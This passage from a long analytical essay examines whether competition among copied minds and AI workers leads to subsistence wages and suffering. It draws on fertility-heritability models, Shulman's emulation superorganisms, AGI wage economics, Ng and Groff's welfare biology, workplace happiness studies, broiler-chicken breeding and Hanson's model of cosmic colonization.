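Many of the bad outcomes described so far begin with poverty. Premise 2 is that the number of minds grows until each has barely enough to survive and reproduce. The case for it starts with a comparison of how fast minds can multiply and how fast they can reach new resources.

### Why growth has to stop

Suppose a civilization expands in every direction at the speed of light. The volume it has reached grows with the cube of time, so it is eight times as large after 200 years as after 100. Over that same century, a population that doubled every year would grow by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

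Slower growth only delays the problem. The table shows a population that grows 1% a year, roughly humanity's rate in 2009, with every quantity scaled to equal 1 in year 100.

| Year | Volume reached | Population | Volume per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 200 | 8 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 300 | 27 | 7.3 | 3.7 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7,750 | 0.13 |
| 2,000 | 8,000 | 160 million | 0.00005 |

Everyone gets richer at first. But after about year 300 the volume grows by less than 1% a year, and the population eventually overtakes it.

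Growth in numbers therefore has to stop, but it could stop at any standard of living. The valley that feeds 1,000 people at bare subsistence could also support 500 people on double rations forever, if they had only enough children to replace themselves. The population would reach 1,000 only if some people kept multiplying as long as there was any food to spare, they could get that food, and nobody stopped them.

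Generosity wouldn't prevent poverty if uploads could copy themselves without limit. Bostrom points out that a program guaranteeing them a minimum income would quickly go bankrupt. If the recipients doubled every day, a fund that could support a billion times their original number would be too small after about 30 days.

### Why people are rich now

Average income can rise only while the economy grows faster than the population. Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* puts economic growth at about 3% a year over the three decades before it was published, and population growth at just over 1%. At those rates, average income doubles about every 35 years.

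Bostrom attributes this temporary disequilibrium to slow reproduction and people's limited desire for children. The limited desire seems to matter more. If every woman had nine children, like the Hutterites he describes, and nearly all of them survived, the population would grow about 5% a year with 30-year generations, which is faster than the economy grew in his figures. Biological reproduction could therefore bring back Malthusian conditions, and the main obstacle is that few people want nine children.

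Bostrom expects selection to weaken that obstacle if present conditions last. People might develop an instinctive dislike of contraception, or cultures that oppose birth control might spread faster than any gene.

### Whether selection will raise human fertility

The number of children people have runs in families. In one Danish sample, the 8.8% of people who had at least four siblings accounted for 15.1% of the births to their generation by the end of 1994. In countries where birth rates have already fallen, most estimates of the heritability of number of children, the share of the variation that genetic differences explain, are between 0.2 and 0.4. *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility* cites a lower estimate of about 0.15, from a study that controlled carefully for outside influences.

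Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, calculated what this could mean for world population. They started with the United Nations' forecasting method, which assumes that fertility in countries with low birth rates fluctuates around a long-term average. They replaced that assumption with a standard equation for inherited traits:

change in fertility every five years = (h² / g) × (θ − f)

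Here h² is heritability, which they set at 0.3, and g is the number of five-year periods in a generation, which they set at six. As for family size, f is the average number of children per woman, and θ is the number of children in the average child's family. Larger families count more times in θ, once for each child, so θ is higher than f. For example, if one woman has one child and another has three, f is 2 and θ is 2.5.

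With the distribution of family sizes that Collins and Page use, θ is always one more than f. Fertility therefore rises by 0.05 children per woman every five years, or 0.3 per generation. Their median forecasts were as follows.

| | Standard method | With inheritance |
|---|---|---|
| World fertility, 2095–2100 | 1.82 | 2.21 |
| European fertility | 1.83 | 2.46 |
| North American fertility | 1.85 | 2.67 |
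| World population, 2100 | 11.3 billion | 12.4 billion |

If heritability were 0.15, fertility would rise half as fast. The equation also has no term that would stop the rise. Collins and Page acknowledge that new ways of living could delay it, as education, women's employment and better contraception may have done before.

Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, object that inheritance alone can't guarantee growth. In their model, women in a high-fertility group have F daughters each, and a fraction p of those daughters also have large families. If nobody joins from outside, the group shrinks whenever p × F is less than 1. It would shrink, for example, if women had 1.2 daughters each and 80% of those daughters followed their mothers, since p × F would be 0.96. In their full example, a quarter of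 the daughters of low-fertility women switch to having larger families, and the whole population still shrinks by about 1.3% a generation in the long run.

They also show that fertility is falling in groups where it has been high. They compared how many children women born between 1950 and 1989 had by age 30 in 48 mostly developing countries, and the number fell in all but two. It also fell in all 16 groups of Indian women they studied, divided by region, religion, education and whether they lived in a city. In the United States, religious women still have more children than other women, but family size fell by about 20% in both groups between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s. The share of Americans who call themselves religious fell from 57% in 1988 to 43% in 2019.

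A group with extremely high fertility could grow even if most of its children left. If Hutterite women have about nine children each, or 4.5 daughters, the group grows as long as more than 22% of those daughters keep to its customs. But the figure of nine comes from research published decades ago, and fertility has fallen in many other groups, which is a reason to doubt that it will stay so high among the Hutterites.

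Genetic selection may also favor traits other than a desire for children. In *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans*, Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui (2022) studied 409,629 British people using scores that combine many small genetic effects. Scores that predicted higher earnings, more education and better health also predicted fewer children. The pattern was reversed among older parents, so it may depend on when people start families.

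Selection probably pushes fertility up in biological humans, but so far cultural change has pushed it down more. Hanson notes in *How Long Will Population Fall?* that many people expect selection to end the coming fall in population, while according to other papers, fertility could drop far below replacement if inheritance doesn't raise it. Even Collins and Page's forecast implies average population growth of only about 0.6% a year from 2015 to 2100, which modest economic growth would exceed.

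The objection from Arenberg and colleagues is much weaker for copied minds. A daughter may reject her mother's way of life, but a copy starts with all its original's desires. If 99% of copies stay as willing to copy themselves as their originals were, a group grows whenever its members leave an average of at least 1.02 successors. A copy's desires can change later, but a population that doubles in days leaves little time for that.

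### Who could stay rich

Wei Dai's 2009 post *Non-Malthusian Scenarios*, a reply to Hanson, lists six ways average living standards might stay well above subsistence. In one, a world power limits reproduction everywhere, though enforcement would be a problem. In another, nations or even families are secure enough to limit their own numbers and keep everyone else out.

Hanson replied that security would protect only the places that had it. His prediction was mostly about median income, and most people could still be poor even if a few nations stayed small and rich. Dai asked why the median should matter more than the average. Suppose 999 minds each have an income of 10, which is bare subsistence, and one owner has an income of 9,990. The average is then about 20, twice subsistence, although 99.9% of the minds live at subsistence. That one owner might be enough to achieve Bostrom's aim of keeping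 resources in the hands of agents who enjoy life, but someone worried about suffering would care more about the other 999.

The owner stays rich by choosing not to multiply. Econlib (2009) made a similar point about Hanson's forecast, arguing that our descendants would be poor because they cared more about having children than we do, not because anyone forced them to be. A "quirky" descendant who preferred another kind of life could still afford it. This is a good answer for someone who inherits property and can keep it, but it doesn't help a new copy that owns nothing and has to compete for work with others exactly like it.

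Dai also suggested that powerful nations might need the right mix of people and machines, so a nation that spent too much on raising people would fall behind. Hanson was unimpressed and advised him to learn more growth theory. The idea might work for biological humans, who are expensive to raise, but a copied mind is also a machine, and adding one is profitable whenever it earns more than it costs. A commenter suggested that specialized systems without feelings might do most of the work. If so, there might be few minds of any kind, and therefore few poor ones.

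The other possibilities on the list are ideas that persuade people to spend their money on spreading those ideas instead of on children, regular disasters that keep the population down, leaving survivors comfortable only because others died, and unlimited economic growth. Unlimited growth would require the economic value of each atom to keep rising forever, or a supply of new universes that people could move into.

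Dai has become less hopeful about the list. In a March 2026 comment, he wrote that most of the scenarios that avoid both poverty and a singleton aren't very plausible or attractive.

### Groups of copies that limit themselves

A reader of Dai's post pointed out that the cells in a human body don't multiply until they run out of food. Most stop dividing when they receive the right signals, and the immune system kills most of those that don't. Related copies might restrain one another in a similar way.

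Shulman (2010) argues in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that competition would favor superorganisms, which are groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. A superorganism could train copies of the same worker in thousands of different ways, keep the copy that learned best and delete the others. It could also replace its members with saved copies before their loyalties could change.

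Such a group can profit by limiting how many copies it makes. In the earlier example, accountants cost $10,000 a year to run, and clients spend $100 million a year on accounting. Suppose a group finds a way to run equally good accountants for $9,000. If its members copied themselves freely, there would soon be about 11,100 of them, each earning $9,000, just enough to cover their running costs. If the group stopped at 10,000 and charged just under $10,000 for each, it would keep its rivals out and make nearly $10 million a year. An ordinary inventor would need patents to stop others from copying the improved worker, but the members of a superorganism would limit their own copying.

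The group would then have a surplus, but its members might receive none of it. Shulman expects superorganisms to spend such profits on more experiments and other projects. Superorganisms would also compete with each other, and a small advantage could let one expand enormously while others fell below subsistence. Restraint within each group therefore doesn't guarantee that the groups will stay rich, though a reader of Dai's post thought selection between such large units would be less intense than selection between individuals.

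Shulman thinks superorganisms would need few founders. He cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers thought, or leaned toward thinking, that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought that she dies. The survey didn't cover whether people would die for an existing copy, which is closer to what superorganisms require. But a few willing people would be enough if copying were cheap, and others might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers sometimes accept death for their country.

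This willingness could make superorganisms dangerous neighbors. Shulman imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other in a surprise attack, though the victim's retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. Ordinary people would regard that as a terrible loss, but a superorganism could regard it as routine deletion and restore its numbers in three or four doublings.

A government staffed by such copies could assign one to watch each resident, and its police would never lose their loyalty. Shulman warns that the result might be a permanent totalitarian state. The same methods could enforce a liberal constitution, or let rival states form joint inspection teams to check that everyone was keeping a treaty. He concludes that superorganisms would make a singleton easier to create. This would reduce the danger from unrestrained competition but increase the danger of a world ruler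 with bad values.

Experiments that alter emulations' brains could also cause suffering directly. Shulman expects most such experiments to leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill. A group that ran millions of them could create a great deal of misery even if its successful workers were content, although it would have a reason to delete the failures quickly.

### Wages and ownership

Economists have recently studied a related question in which the cheap workers are AI systems. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could push human wages below what people need to stay alive, though he acknowledges that average wages have risen through two centuries of automation.

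Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more optimistic about total wages. He assumes that computers can eventually do every kind of valuable work and that computing power grows without limit. If computers end up doing some of every kind of work, output becomes

Y = A × (Q + L)

where Q is the economy's computing power, L is the computing power that would be needed to replace all human workers, and A is the output from each unit of computing power. A worker earns A times the computing power needed to replace her. If Q doubles, output nearly doubles but her wage stays the same, so labor's share of income falls towards zero.

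Restrepo also shows that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI. They could always withdraw to a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so in a competitive market, employers outside the zone would have to pay them at least that much. Some individuals could still earn less. The result assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. If the zone needed farmland that data centers also wanted, its residents might be unable to afford the rent, and total wages could fall.

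A formula from *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) shows how wages can fall while output rises:

Y = K^α × (H + φa)^(1−α)

K is ordinary capital such as buildings, H is human labor, a is the amount of AI capital, and φ is the number of workers that each unit of AI replaces. Suppose α is one third and K stays fixed. If AI makes the total supply of labor, human and artificial, eight times as large, output quadruples and the wage halves. The income from each unit of AI halves too, because AI systems compete with one another as well as with people. The owners of K do best, since their income quadruples.

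*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) predicts a similar result if AI remains under human control. The paper argues that the main bottleneck will be the hardware that AI software needs, such as computers and robots, and expects the hardware's share of income to approach 100%. Only policies that reach the owners of this hardware would then do much to reduce inequality. Governments could give everyone a share of the capital, or tax it to pay for a basic income.

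AI need not lower every worker's wages. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) divides workers into three types. Wages fall for those whom AI can replace, even as output rises, because they have to compete with AI on price. Wages rise faster than output for those who help produce AI, and in line with output for those who do neither. But if computers can do everything, as Restrepo assumes, every worker would eventually have to compete with them.

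Falling wages might halt automation as long as workers' savings are needed to help pay for it. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) studies when those savings would no longer be needed. It treats artificial labor as something people can own, and assumes that its owners, the owners of other capital and workers each save part of their income. Suppose automation needs investment of 20 a year. If the two groups of owners receive 60 and save 30% of it, they provide only 18, and workers' savings have to supply the rest. If the owners' income rises to 70, they save 21 and no longer need the workers' savings. This could happen even if total output fell slightly, as long as enough income moved from workers to owners.

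Most people could still be well off. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect wages to collapse but living standards to rise sharply, because people also have other income, including from investments. They wrote it for Mechanize, a company with an interest in automation. Their conclusion holds only if people own enough capital or receive enough from those who do. Restrepo expects most income to go to the owners of computing power, and suggests paying a universal income or treating computing power as a public resource.

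### Low wages and low welfare

The economic models could describe a world in which every human is rich and most minds own nothing. A retired investor may live very comfortably without a wage. An emulation that rents its hardware may spend its whole wage on keeping itself running, and be poor even if it enjoys every day. An AI worker that somebody owns has no income, and if it can feel, its welfare depends on how its owner designs and treats it.

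Poverty makes misery harder to escape. A worker with savings can refuse a cruel employer or pay to have her mind altered so that the work is bearable. A copy that needs each hour's wage to pay for its next hour of existence can do neither.

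## Would the minds that win suffer, enjoy their lives or feel nothing?

A copy that can't quit suffers only if it can feel and its work feels bad. Without premises 4 and 5, the argument predicts a future with less value but no suffering. Nobody has yet observed minds built for this kind of competition, but selection has been shaping animals for hundreds of millions of years, and a few economists and biologists have tried to work out how this has affected their welfare.

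### What pain and pleasure are for

Simple animals can live by fixed responses. *Towards Welfare Biology* (Ng, 1995) gives the example of a frog, which swallows small moving objects and may starve while surrounded by insects that keep still. A goose that sees an egg outside her nest rolls it back with her bill. She will do the same with a beer bottle, and if someone takes the egg away halfway through, she continues the rolling motion without it.

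Ng, an economist, argues that fixed responses stop working when an animal's surroundings get complicated, because its genes can't hold an instruction for every situation. The oystercatcher, a shorebird, has to learn how to open mussels. Slow learners often die, but a bird that has learned can use the skill on other shellfish. An animal this free to choose its behavior needs a motive to do what helps it reproduce, and according to Ng, pleasure and pain provide it. Eating when hungry feels good, and injuries hurt. Because the animal can compare pleasure and pain on a single scale, it can weigh a meal against the risk of a bite.

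Ng thinks consciousness must also use some of the brain's energy. The human brain makes up 2% to 3% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy. If Ng is right, consciousness survives only where it helps animals reproduce more than its energy use hinders them. This matters for premise 4 because a designer might find a way to get the same flexibility with less energy.

### Ng's case that suffering predominates

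Ng's first argument is based on how few offspring survive to breed. A bullfrog lays 6,000 to 20,000 eggs at a time, and a scallop can lay two million. In a stable population, each mother leaves on average one daughter who grows up to breed. Nearly all the others starve or get eaten, most before they mature, and Ng finds it hard to imagine that such lives contain more enjoyment than suffering.

Selection for fast growth can make this worse. Suppose each adult has ten offspring, of which three survive, and count a survivor's life as +2 and an early death as −1. The ten offspring have a total welfare of −1, and the population triples every generation. If each adult had only five offspring and two survived, the total would be +1, but the population would only double. Starting from equal numbers, the first type would be about 3,300 times as numerous as the second after 20 generations. Shulman's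 superorganisms might follow the same pattern, since a group that trains a thousand copies of a worker and keeps the best one discards the other 999.

Ng also asked why failure should hurt at all. An animal would have the same incentive to eat if starving felt mildly pleasant and eating felt wonderful, since only the difference matters. He answered that as a feeling of either kind gets stronger, each further increase takes more energy than the last. For example, a feeling of strength 5 might take 25 units of energy and one of strength 10 might take 100. An animal that feels +10 when it succeeds and 0 when it fails would then use 100 units over one success and one failure. An animal that feels +5 when it succeeds and −5 when it fails would have the same incentive but use only 50.

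From this he tried to prove that total suffering exceeds total enjoyment, provided that the two kinds of feeling require equal energy and that each extra unit of energy produces less feeling than the last. He called the result the "Buddhist Premise".

### The error in the proof

Ng later found, with the economist Zach Groff, that the result doesn't follow. In Groff and Ng (2019), *Does Suffering Dominate Enjoyment in the Animal Kingdom?*, *n* is the number of animals that fail for each one that succeeds. A success brings enjoyment *E* at a cost of *C*ᴇ, and a failure brings suffering *S* at a cost of *C*s. Selection favors the largest gap between success and failure that a fixed budget can pay for, which happens when

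*n* × *E*′(*C*ᴇ) = *S*′(*C*s)

Here *E*′ and *S*′ are the extra enjoyment and suffering that one more unit of resources would produce. Suffering takes more resources when failure is common, because *n* animals use them, so more animals suffer but each suffers less. In 1995, Ng had assumed that the greater number of sufferers always outweighs the reduction in each one's suffering.

It may not. Suppose the strength of a feeling equals the resources behind it raised to some power, and eight animals fail for each that succeeds. The suffering in one failure counts as 1 in the table.

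| Power | Enjoyment in one success | Suffering in eight failures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 2 | 8 | Suffering is 4 times as great |
| 1/2 | 8 | 8 | Equal |
| 3/4 | 512 | 8 | Enjoyment is 64 times as great |

All three rows satisfy Ng's original assumptions. The corrected proof needs a stronger assumption, that each extra unit of resources adds less than the last even to the square of the feeling. In this example, the power must be below 1/2. Groff and Ng found no biological evidence on whether this assumption is true, so they conclude that we can't determine from evolutionary theory alone whether suffering or enjoyment is greater.

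Groff and Ng also tried a logarithmic function, ln(α*C* + 1), because perception is often logarithmic. People who can just tell a 10-centimeter line from an 11-centimeter one can't tell 100 centimeters from 101, but they can tell 100 from 110. With this function, the balance of suffering and enjoyment depends on the average budget per animal, *M*, and on α, which measures how much feeling the resources produce. With eight failures for each success, suffering exceeds enjoyment only if α*M* is above about 1.4. Suffering is therefore more likely to exceed enjoyment in animals with more intense experiences. The same might be true of large artificial minds, though Groff and Ng note that a bigger brain may need more resources to produce the same feeling.

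*How much do wild animals suffer* (Groff, 2019) notes that many academic and popular works on wild animals cite the 1995 paper for the claim that suffering predominates. Correcting the paper's model removes one argument for that claim but doesn't refute it, because the corrected model is equally compatible with a very unhappy natural world.

### What the models leave out

The correction gave some people a reason for optimism. If an animal is almost certain to die young, intense pain would do little to save it, so perhaps its death doesn't hurt much. In *Don’t overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments* (Gloor, 2026), Lukas Gloor finds this plausible for adult mayflies, which live for only a day or two and so have little long-term use for their limbs, but not for baby sea turtles. Most of the turtles die almost at once, but one that survives may live for 50 to 80 years and needs pain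 to learn to protect its limbs. There is no selection pressure to delay pain until the dangerous stage is over.

The models also treat feelings as lessons from single events. But hunger and fear keep an animal's attention on a problem until the animal solves it. An animal that got used to constant hunger would stop looking for food, so hunger can't fade however common it is. Prey animals stay anxious even when no predator is near. Gloor expects such background states to be negative more often than positive, because a body can go wrong in many ways but work well in only a few.

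Some suffering has no function. Parasites can cause years of pain that the host can do nothing about, and animals get arthritis after they have finished breeding. Gloor points out that no equally common malfunction causes lasting pleasure. An animal in chronic pain can often still reproduce, while one in permanent bliss would probably stop doing what it needs to survive.

This asymmetry would also hold in an economy. An employer can tolerate a worker's misery as long as her output doesn't fall, but not bliss that stops her working. The asymmetry gives some support to premise 5, but it shows only that competition permits misery, since a designer who could remove a worker's arthritis for free would have no reason to leave it in.

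Copies of human brains would start with all this inherited machinery. Gloor also relays Michael St Jules's argument that animals' welfare tends to fall when their surroundings change, because they evolved to fit the old ones and most random changes make the fit worse. An emulation's surroundings would be about as unfamiliar as possible. That counts somewhat against Hanson's claim that copied workers would value their lives, though people could choose an emulation's surroundings to make her comfortable, which nobody does for wild animals.

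### Do happier workers produce more?

If happiness makes workers more productive, competition should favor it. In *Happiness and Productivity*, Oswald, Proto and Sgroi (2015) report three kinds of experiment in which they made randomly chosen people happier and then measured their work at a task that paid by the piece. The happier people produced about 12% more. According to the Social Market Foundation's briefing, over 700 people took part, and the researchers cheered people up with a ten-minute comedy clip or drinks. In the 2009 version of the paper, happier people got through more of the task, but the quality of each piece didn't change.

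A comedy clip changes someone's mood briefly. A fourth experiment looked at bereavement and serious illness in the family, and people who were less happy after such events were also less productive. This is weaker evidence of cause and effect because researchers can't assign these events at random, but it concerns a much deeper kind of unhappiness.

In *Does Employee Happiness Have an Impact on Productivity?*, Bellet, De Neve and Ward (2022) studied 1,793 telesales workers at 11 British Telecom call centers. Every week for six months, the workers reported how happy they had felt by clicking on one of five faces in an email. Simply comparing these answers with sales would be misleading, because good sales may themselves make people happy. The researchers therefore used gloomy weather, which they expected to change mood without affecting sales in any other way.

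Some call centers were glass towers and others were like warehouses with almost no windows, so gloomy weather lowered workers' mood more at some centers than at others. Customers called from all over the country and reached whichever suitable worker was free, so the researchers could infer little about callers' mood from bad weather outside a call center.

A one-point rise in workers' happiness on a scale from 0 to 10 led to about three more sales a week, or 12% more than the usual 25. Happier workers mostly turned more of their calls into sales, rather than taking fewer breaks or working longer hours. The effect was strong when they had to persuade a customer to renew a contract, but negligible for routine orders. This lends some support to Bostrom's scenario of all work and no fun, since cheerfulness may not help with dull, repetitive work.

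Not every study agrees. The 2020 version of Bellet and colleagues' paper mentions research in which American call-center workers who were in a better mood worked more slowly. Most of the workers studied weren't in sales.

Even the favorable results are about small rises in mood, so they don't show that productive workers have good lives. At British Telecom, the most common answer to the weekly question was the unhappiest face. A worker whose mood rises from 2 to 3 on a ten-point scale may sell more and still be unhappy.

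The cost of making people happier also matters. The emulated accountant's work is worth $10,000 a year, so if one more point of happiness raised her output by 12%, that point would be worth $1,200 a year to her employer. Competition would spread the improvement if it cost $500 a year, but if it cost $3,000, an employer who paid for it would lose money and might go out of business.

### Chickens bred for growth

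Breeders have selected meat chickens very strongly for output. In *Growth, Efficiency, and Yield of Commercial Broilers from 1957, 1978, and 2005*, Zuidhof and colleagues (2014) gave the same feed to modern (2005) birds and to birds from a line unchanged since 1957. At 56 days old, the 2005 birds weighed 4,202 grams on average, more than four times the 1957 birds' average of 905 grams.

Many chickens bred for fast growth have trouble walking. *Leg Disorders in Broiler Chickens* (Knowles et al., 2008) reports how well 51,000 birds in British commercial flocks could walk. At an average age of 40 days, 27.6% walked poorly and 3.3% could hardly walk, and the main risk factors were linked to fast growth. If lameness hurts a chicken roughly as it hurts a person, selection for output has caused pain in billions of birds.

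A grower loses money when a bird dies early or can't reach its feed. But a bird that limps through its last week still sells by weight, so its pain barely affects the grower's profit. Ng thought that giving overcrowded chickens and pigs 50% more space might reduce their suffering enormously while raising the price of meat only a little. Price competition, however, discourages any one grower from trying it.

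The telesales worker had two protections that the chicken lacked. Her job was to charm customers, so her mood affected what the company earned. She could also resign, so the company had to offer her something better than her other choices. A copied mind might have both protections, one or neither. An emulated negotiator who rents her own hardware is in much the same position as the telesales worker, while a stolen copy doing routine work on a hidden computer is closer to the chicken.

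Chickens may be a misleading comparison for minds in general, though. Breeders selected them for meat, and a chicken can gain weight regardless of what it is thinking. A copied mind would be selected for its thinking, which fear and exhaustion can directly impair. Chickens show that output and welfare can diverge widely under selection, but that divergence might reach a limit sooner in copied minds.

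### Could designed minds work without misery?

David Pearce's "gradients of bliss" would keep the information that pain carries but remove the misery. Suppose a worker feels 0 when she does a job carefully and −10 when she is careless. A designer could add 100 to both, making careful work feel like 100 and careless work like 90. The difference is still 10, so she still prefers to be careful.

This can fail if the worker controls how long the job takes. At −10 an hour she will hurry to finish, but at 90 an hour she may drag it out. The designer could solve this by adding a large reward for finishing, or by making her next activity equally pleasant.

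If Ng's argument also applied to designed minds, blissful workers would be at a more serious disadvantage. In the earlier example, motivating an animal with pleasure alone took twice as much energy as using both pleasure and pain. But Ng was thinking of the energy and tissue an animal's brain needs, and a computer needs about the same resources to store the number 100 as −10.

Such numbers may have nothing to do with feeling, however. A designer could add 100 to every reward and leave the worker just as miserable if her feelings depend on something else, such as whether things are going better or worse than she expected. Pearce's proposal therefore needs a theory of what makes an experience good or bad, and no such theory is widely accepted.

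We also don't know whether fear or joy takes more resources to produce. People usually react more strongly to losses than to gains of the same size, which might suggest that fear is the better motivator. Groff and Ng reply that in the wild, losing food is more likely to kill an animal than finding the same amount is to save it, so animals would be more sensitive to losses even if pain and pleasure took the same resources to produce. A worker with a backup copy doesn't face that danger, so her designer might have less need for fear.

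The model's result is less comforting for skilled workers. Failure is common in nature, but a good accountant succeeds nearly every time. If eight workers succeed for each one that fails, the last row of the table is reversed and total suffering is 64 times as great as total enjoyment. Because failure is rare, the most efficient way to widen the gap between how success and failure feel is to make failure terrible. With a power of 1/4 the result also reverses, and total enjoyment is four times as great as total suffering. The model is too speculative to settle the matter, but the same curve that makes it reassuring about nature implies mostly suffering for skilled workers.

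### Can competition remove consciousness?

A designer might avoid the problem by building workers that feel nothing. Ng argued that the benefits of consciousness outweigh its drawbacks only in situations too complicated for fixed responses. He thought that animals able to make flexible choices must be conscious. But learning alone is not a sign of consciousness, since, as he pointed out, a chess program can learn from experience and a frog's spinal cord can learn a little after losing its connection to the brain.

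In *Consciousness and Competition*, a Forethought podcast interview from November 2025, Carlsmith worries that strong selection for one trait usually sacrifices others, even if the traits go together at first. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest person in the world is probably not the best player. Carlsmith compares consciousness to vacation. People in very demanding jobs may get only as much time off as they need to keep working well, and if someone could build a worker that needed no time off, vacations would disappear. Consciousness, joy and love might disappear in the same way.

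The winners would have to be very intelligent, because a civilization that wants to take over the universe has to build excellent spaceships and understand its rivals. In this they would differ from locusts, which don't plan ahead, and from a cancer, which kills its host and dies with it. In the Forethought conversation, Carlsmith expects such a world to contain "godlike minds", though he says they might not be conscious.

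In a 2025 talk, Carlsmith raised the possibility that any mind that can model the world and itself and notice its own thoughts is conscious. If so, consciousness would survive competition, because a competitor that lost these abilities would probably be outcompeted. He treated this as an open question. He was less hopeful that pleasure would survive in the same way, although it might if it is closely tied to getting what one wants.

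Whether the winning minds feel anything depends largely on what consciousness does. Competition will preserve consciousness if it does useful work that nothing else can do with fewer resources, but will tend to remove it if an unconscious process can. Consciousness may also simply be what certain useful kinds of thinking are like from the inside, in which case removing it would mean giving up the thinking too.

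The case for consciousness is stronger for close copies of human brains than for minds that engineers design from scratch. Carlsmith asks you to imagine discovering that your brain is a computer made of gold. A silver computer running the same program would behave exactly as you do. It would also conclude that it was conscious through the same introspection you use, which doesn't detect what the brain is made of. He is convinced that the silver brain would be conscious.

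Carlsmith is more careful about real brains, which may not be computers. Neurons depend on particular chemicals, and it may be physically impossible to replace neurons one at a time without changing how the brain works. He also thinks defenders of digital consciousness too quickly dismiss the point that a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet. But he thinks the positive arguments that only biological minds can be conscious are very weak. If he is right, an economy of emulations would probably begin with minds that can feel.

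The accountant might not stay conscious. Edits that cut her running costs would tend to spread, and clients would check her accounts but not whether she felt anything while preparing them. If separate processes produce her consciousness and her reports about her feelings, an edit could remove the consciousness and leave the reports intact. This would be much harder to do by accident if introspection is part of being conscious, as the gold-brain argument suggests.

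Carlsmith doesn't think we can rely on great intelligence to protect against suffering. If it is simply true that suffering is bad, a sufficiently intelligent mind might find this out and act on it, but selection for power could prevent that. He asks us to imagine a branch of mathematics in which being wrong makes you more powerful. Selection for intelligence would favor minds that got their mathematics right, but strong enough selection for power would produce minds with a blind spot for that one branch. It could produce a similar blind spot about suffering.

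In his talk, Carlsmith also suggested that we might feel about a fully competitive world much as people feel about nature today, which some love and others find appalling. Since Groff and Ng's correction, neither side can cite evolutionary theory as proof.

### Findings that would shift the odds

Misery would look more likely if engineers found that artificial workers learn faster from signals below neutral than from equally large differences above it, and that the resulting distress doesn't reduce their output. It would also look more likely if strong selection for speed or obedience repeatedly produced artificial minds that, like the lame chicken, yield more but show clear signs of distress. Neither finding would show that most lives were bad, but each would suggest that competition produces suffering even if nobody wants it.

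Evidence that the winning minds would be content would have to go beyond the call-center study's findings. It would help to show that good moods also improve routine work, over years instead of weeks, and among workers who can't leave. It would help even more to show that designers can raise a mind's whole range of feeling without making it slower or less careful, because kind employers could then compete on equal terms.

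We would have more reason to expect the winning minds to feel nothing if engineers identified the processes behind consciousness in the human brain and then built minds that handled new and difficult problems just as well without them. If every attempt to remove those processes made a mind less capable, premise 4 would be much stronger.

That second result would raise the risk of suffering even without any evidence about whether the minds were happy. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the winners can feel and, if they can, a 20% chance that their lives are mostly miserable. The chance of a mostly miserable future is then 10%. Proof that intelligence requires consciousness would double it to 20%, though people who mainly fear an empty universe would welcome that proof.

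All these tests require a way to measure feeling that doesn't depend on asking the subject. Animal researchers already look at brain chemistry, animals' choices, and abnormal repetitive behavior. Copied minds could describe their feelings in words, but selection for willingness to be copied would make those reports hard to trust.

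## Does a race for space reward those who consume fastest?

Premise 3, that competition removes whatever hurts competitors more than it helps them, looks most plausible where unclaimed resources always lie ahead and nobody can enforce rules, as in space beyond the solar system. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modeled a race to settle that space, partly to explain why astronomers see no sign of aliens. Earlier writers had mostly guessed at what advanced civilizations would want. Carl Sagan and William Newman, for example, reasoned that aggressive civilizations would destroy themselves, so only peaceful ones would last long enough to spread. Hanson thought the wishes of most colonists might not matter, because the outer edge of an expansion would be made up of those who had traveled fastest.

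### Seeds and oases

In Hanson's model, useful resources lie in "oases" such as stars, with nearly empty space between them. Colonists send out "seeds", meaning anything that can fly to an oasis and build a colony there. The colony grows for a while, then launches seeds of its own. An empty oasis goes to whoever lands first, since it is hard to see how anyone could enforce property rights against seeds moving at a large fraction of the speed of light.

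The number of seeds that a colony can expect to deliver safely to the next region is

G = R / (C × A)

R is the resources a colony has left after building a launch site, C is the resources needed to make and launch each seed, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the flight. If a colony has 2,000 units left and each seed takes one unit, it can launch 2,000 seeds. If one seed in 1,000 survives, A is 1,000 and G is 2.

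A colony like that wouldn't stay at the front for long. Suppose it grew for 100 years before launching, and its seeds took another 100 years to cross 50 light-years. Its descendants would advance 50 light-years every 200 years, or a quarter of the speed of light. If its resources doubled every ten years, a rival that launched ten years earlier would have half as many seeds, so its G would be 1. The rival's numbers wouldn't grow, but its descendants would cover the same distance in 190 years, about 5% faster, so eventually they would be the only ones at the front.

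Colonists can trade numbers for speed in this way whenever G is above 1, but they die out if G is below 1. The leading edge therefore settles at the highest average speed that keeps G at 1, and on average only one seed from each oasis survives to found a new colony.

Colonists at the front would also spend enormous resources on tougher seeds. Suppose every light-year is equally dangerous and only one plain seed in a trillion survives the trip. A plain seed's chance of surviving half the trip is then one in a million, because a million times a million is a trillion. A seed that is twice as penetrating faces half the danger per light-year, so its chance of surviving the whole trip is one in a million, which is a million times that of a plain seed.

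Doubling a seed's toughness replaces A with its square root, so one in a million of the tougher seeds survives. A million of them are worth a trillion plain ones, so colonists would be willing to spend a million times as much on each. If they doubled the toughness again, a thousand seeds would be enough.

Hanson also found that colonists would have "infinite patience" about investments whose returns keep up with the wave of colonization. If they are ten light-years behind the front when they land, they would value the landing equally whether it happened next century or in a million years. Unlike Christiano's altruists, who are patient because they want to make people happy later, Hanson's colonists are patient only about further expansion and lose interest in places that the front has left behind.

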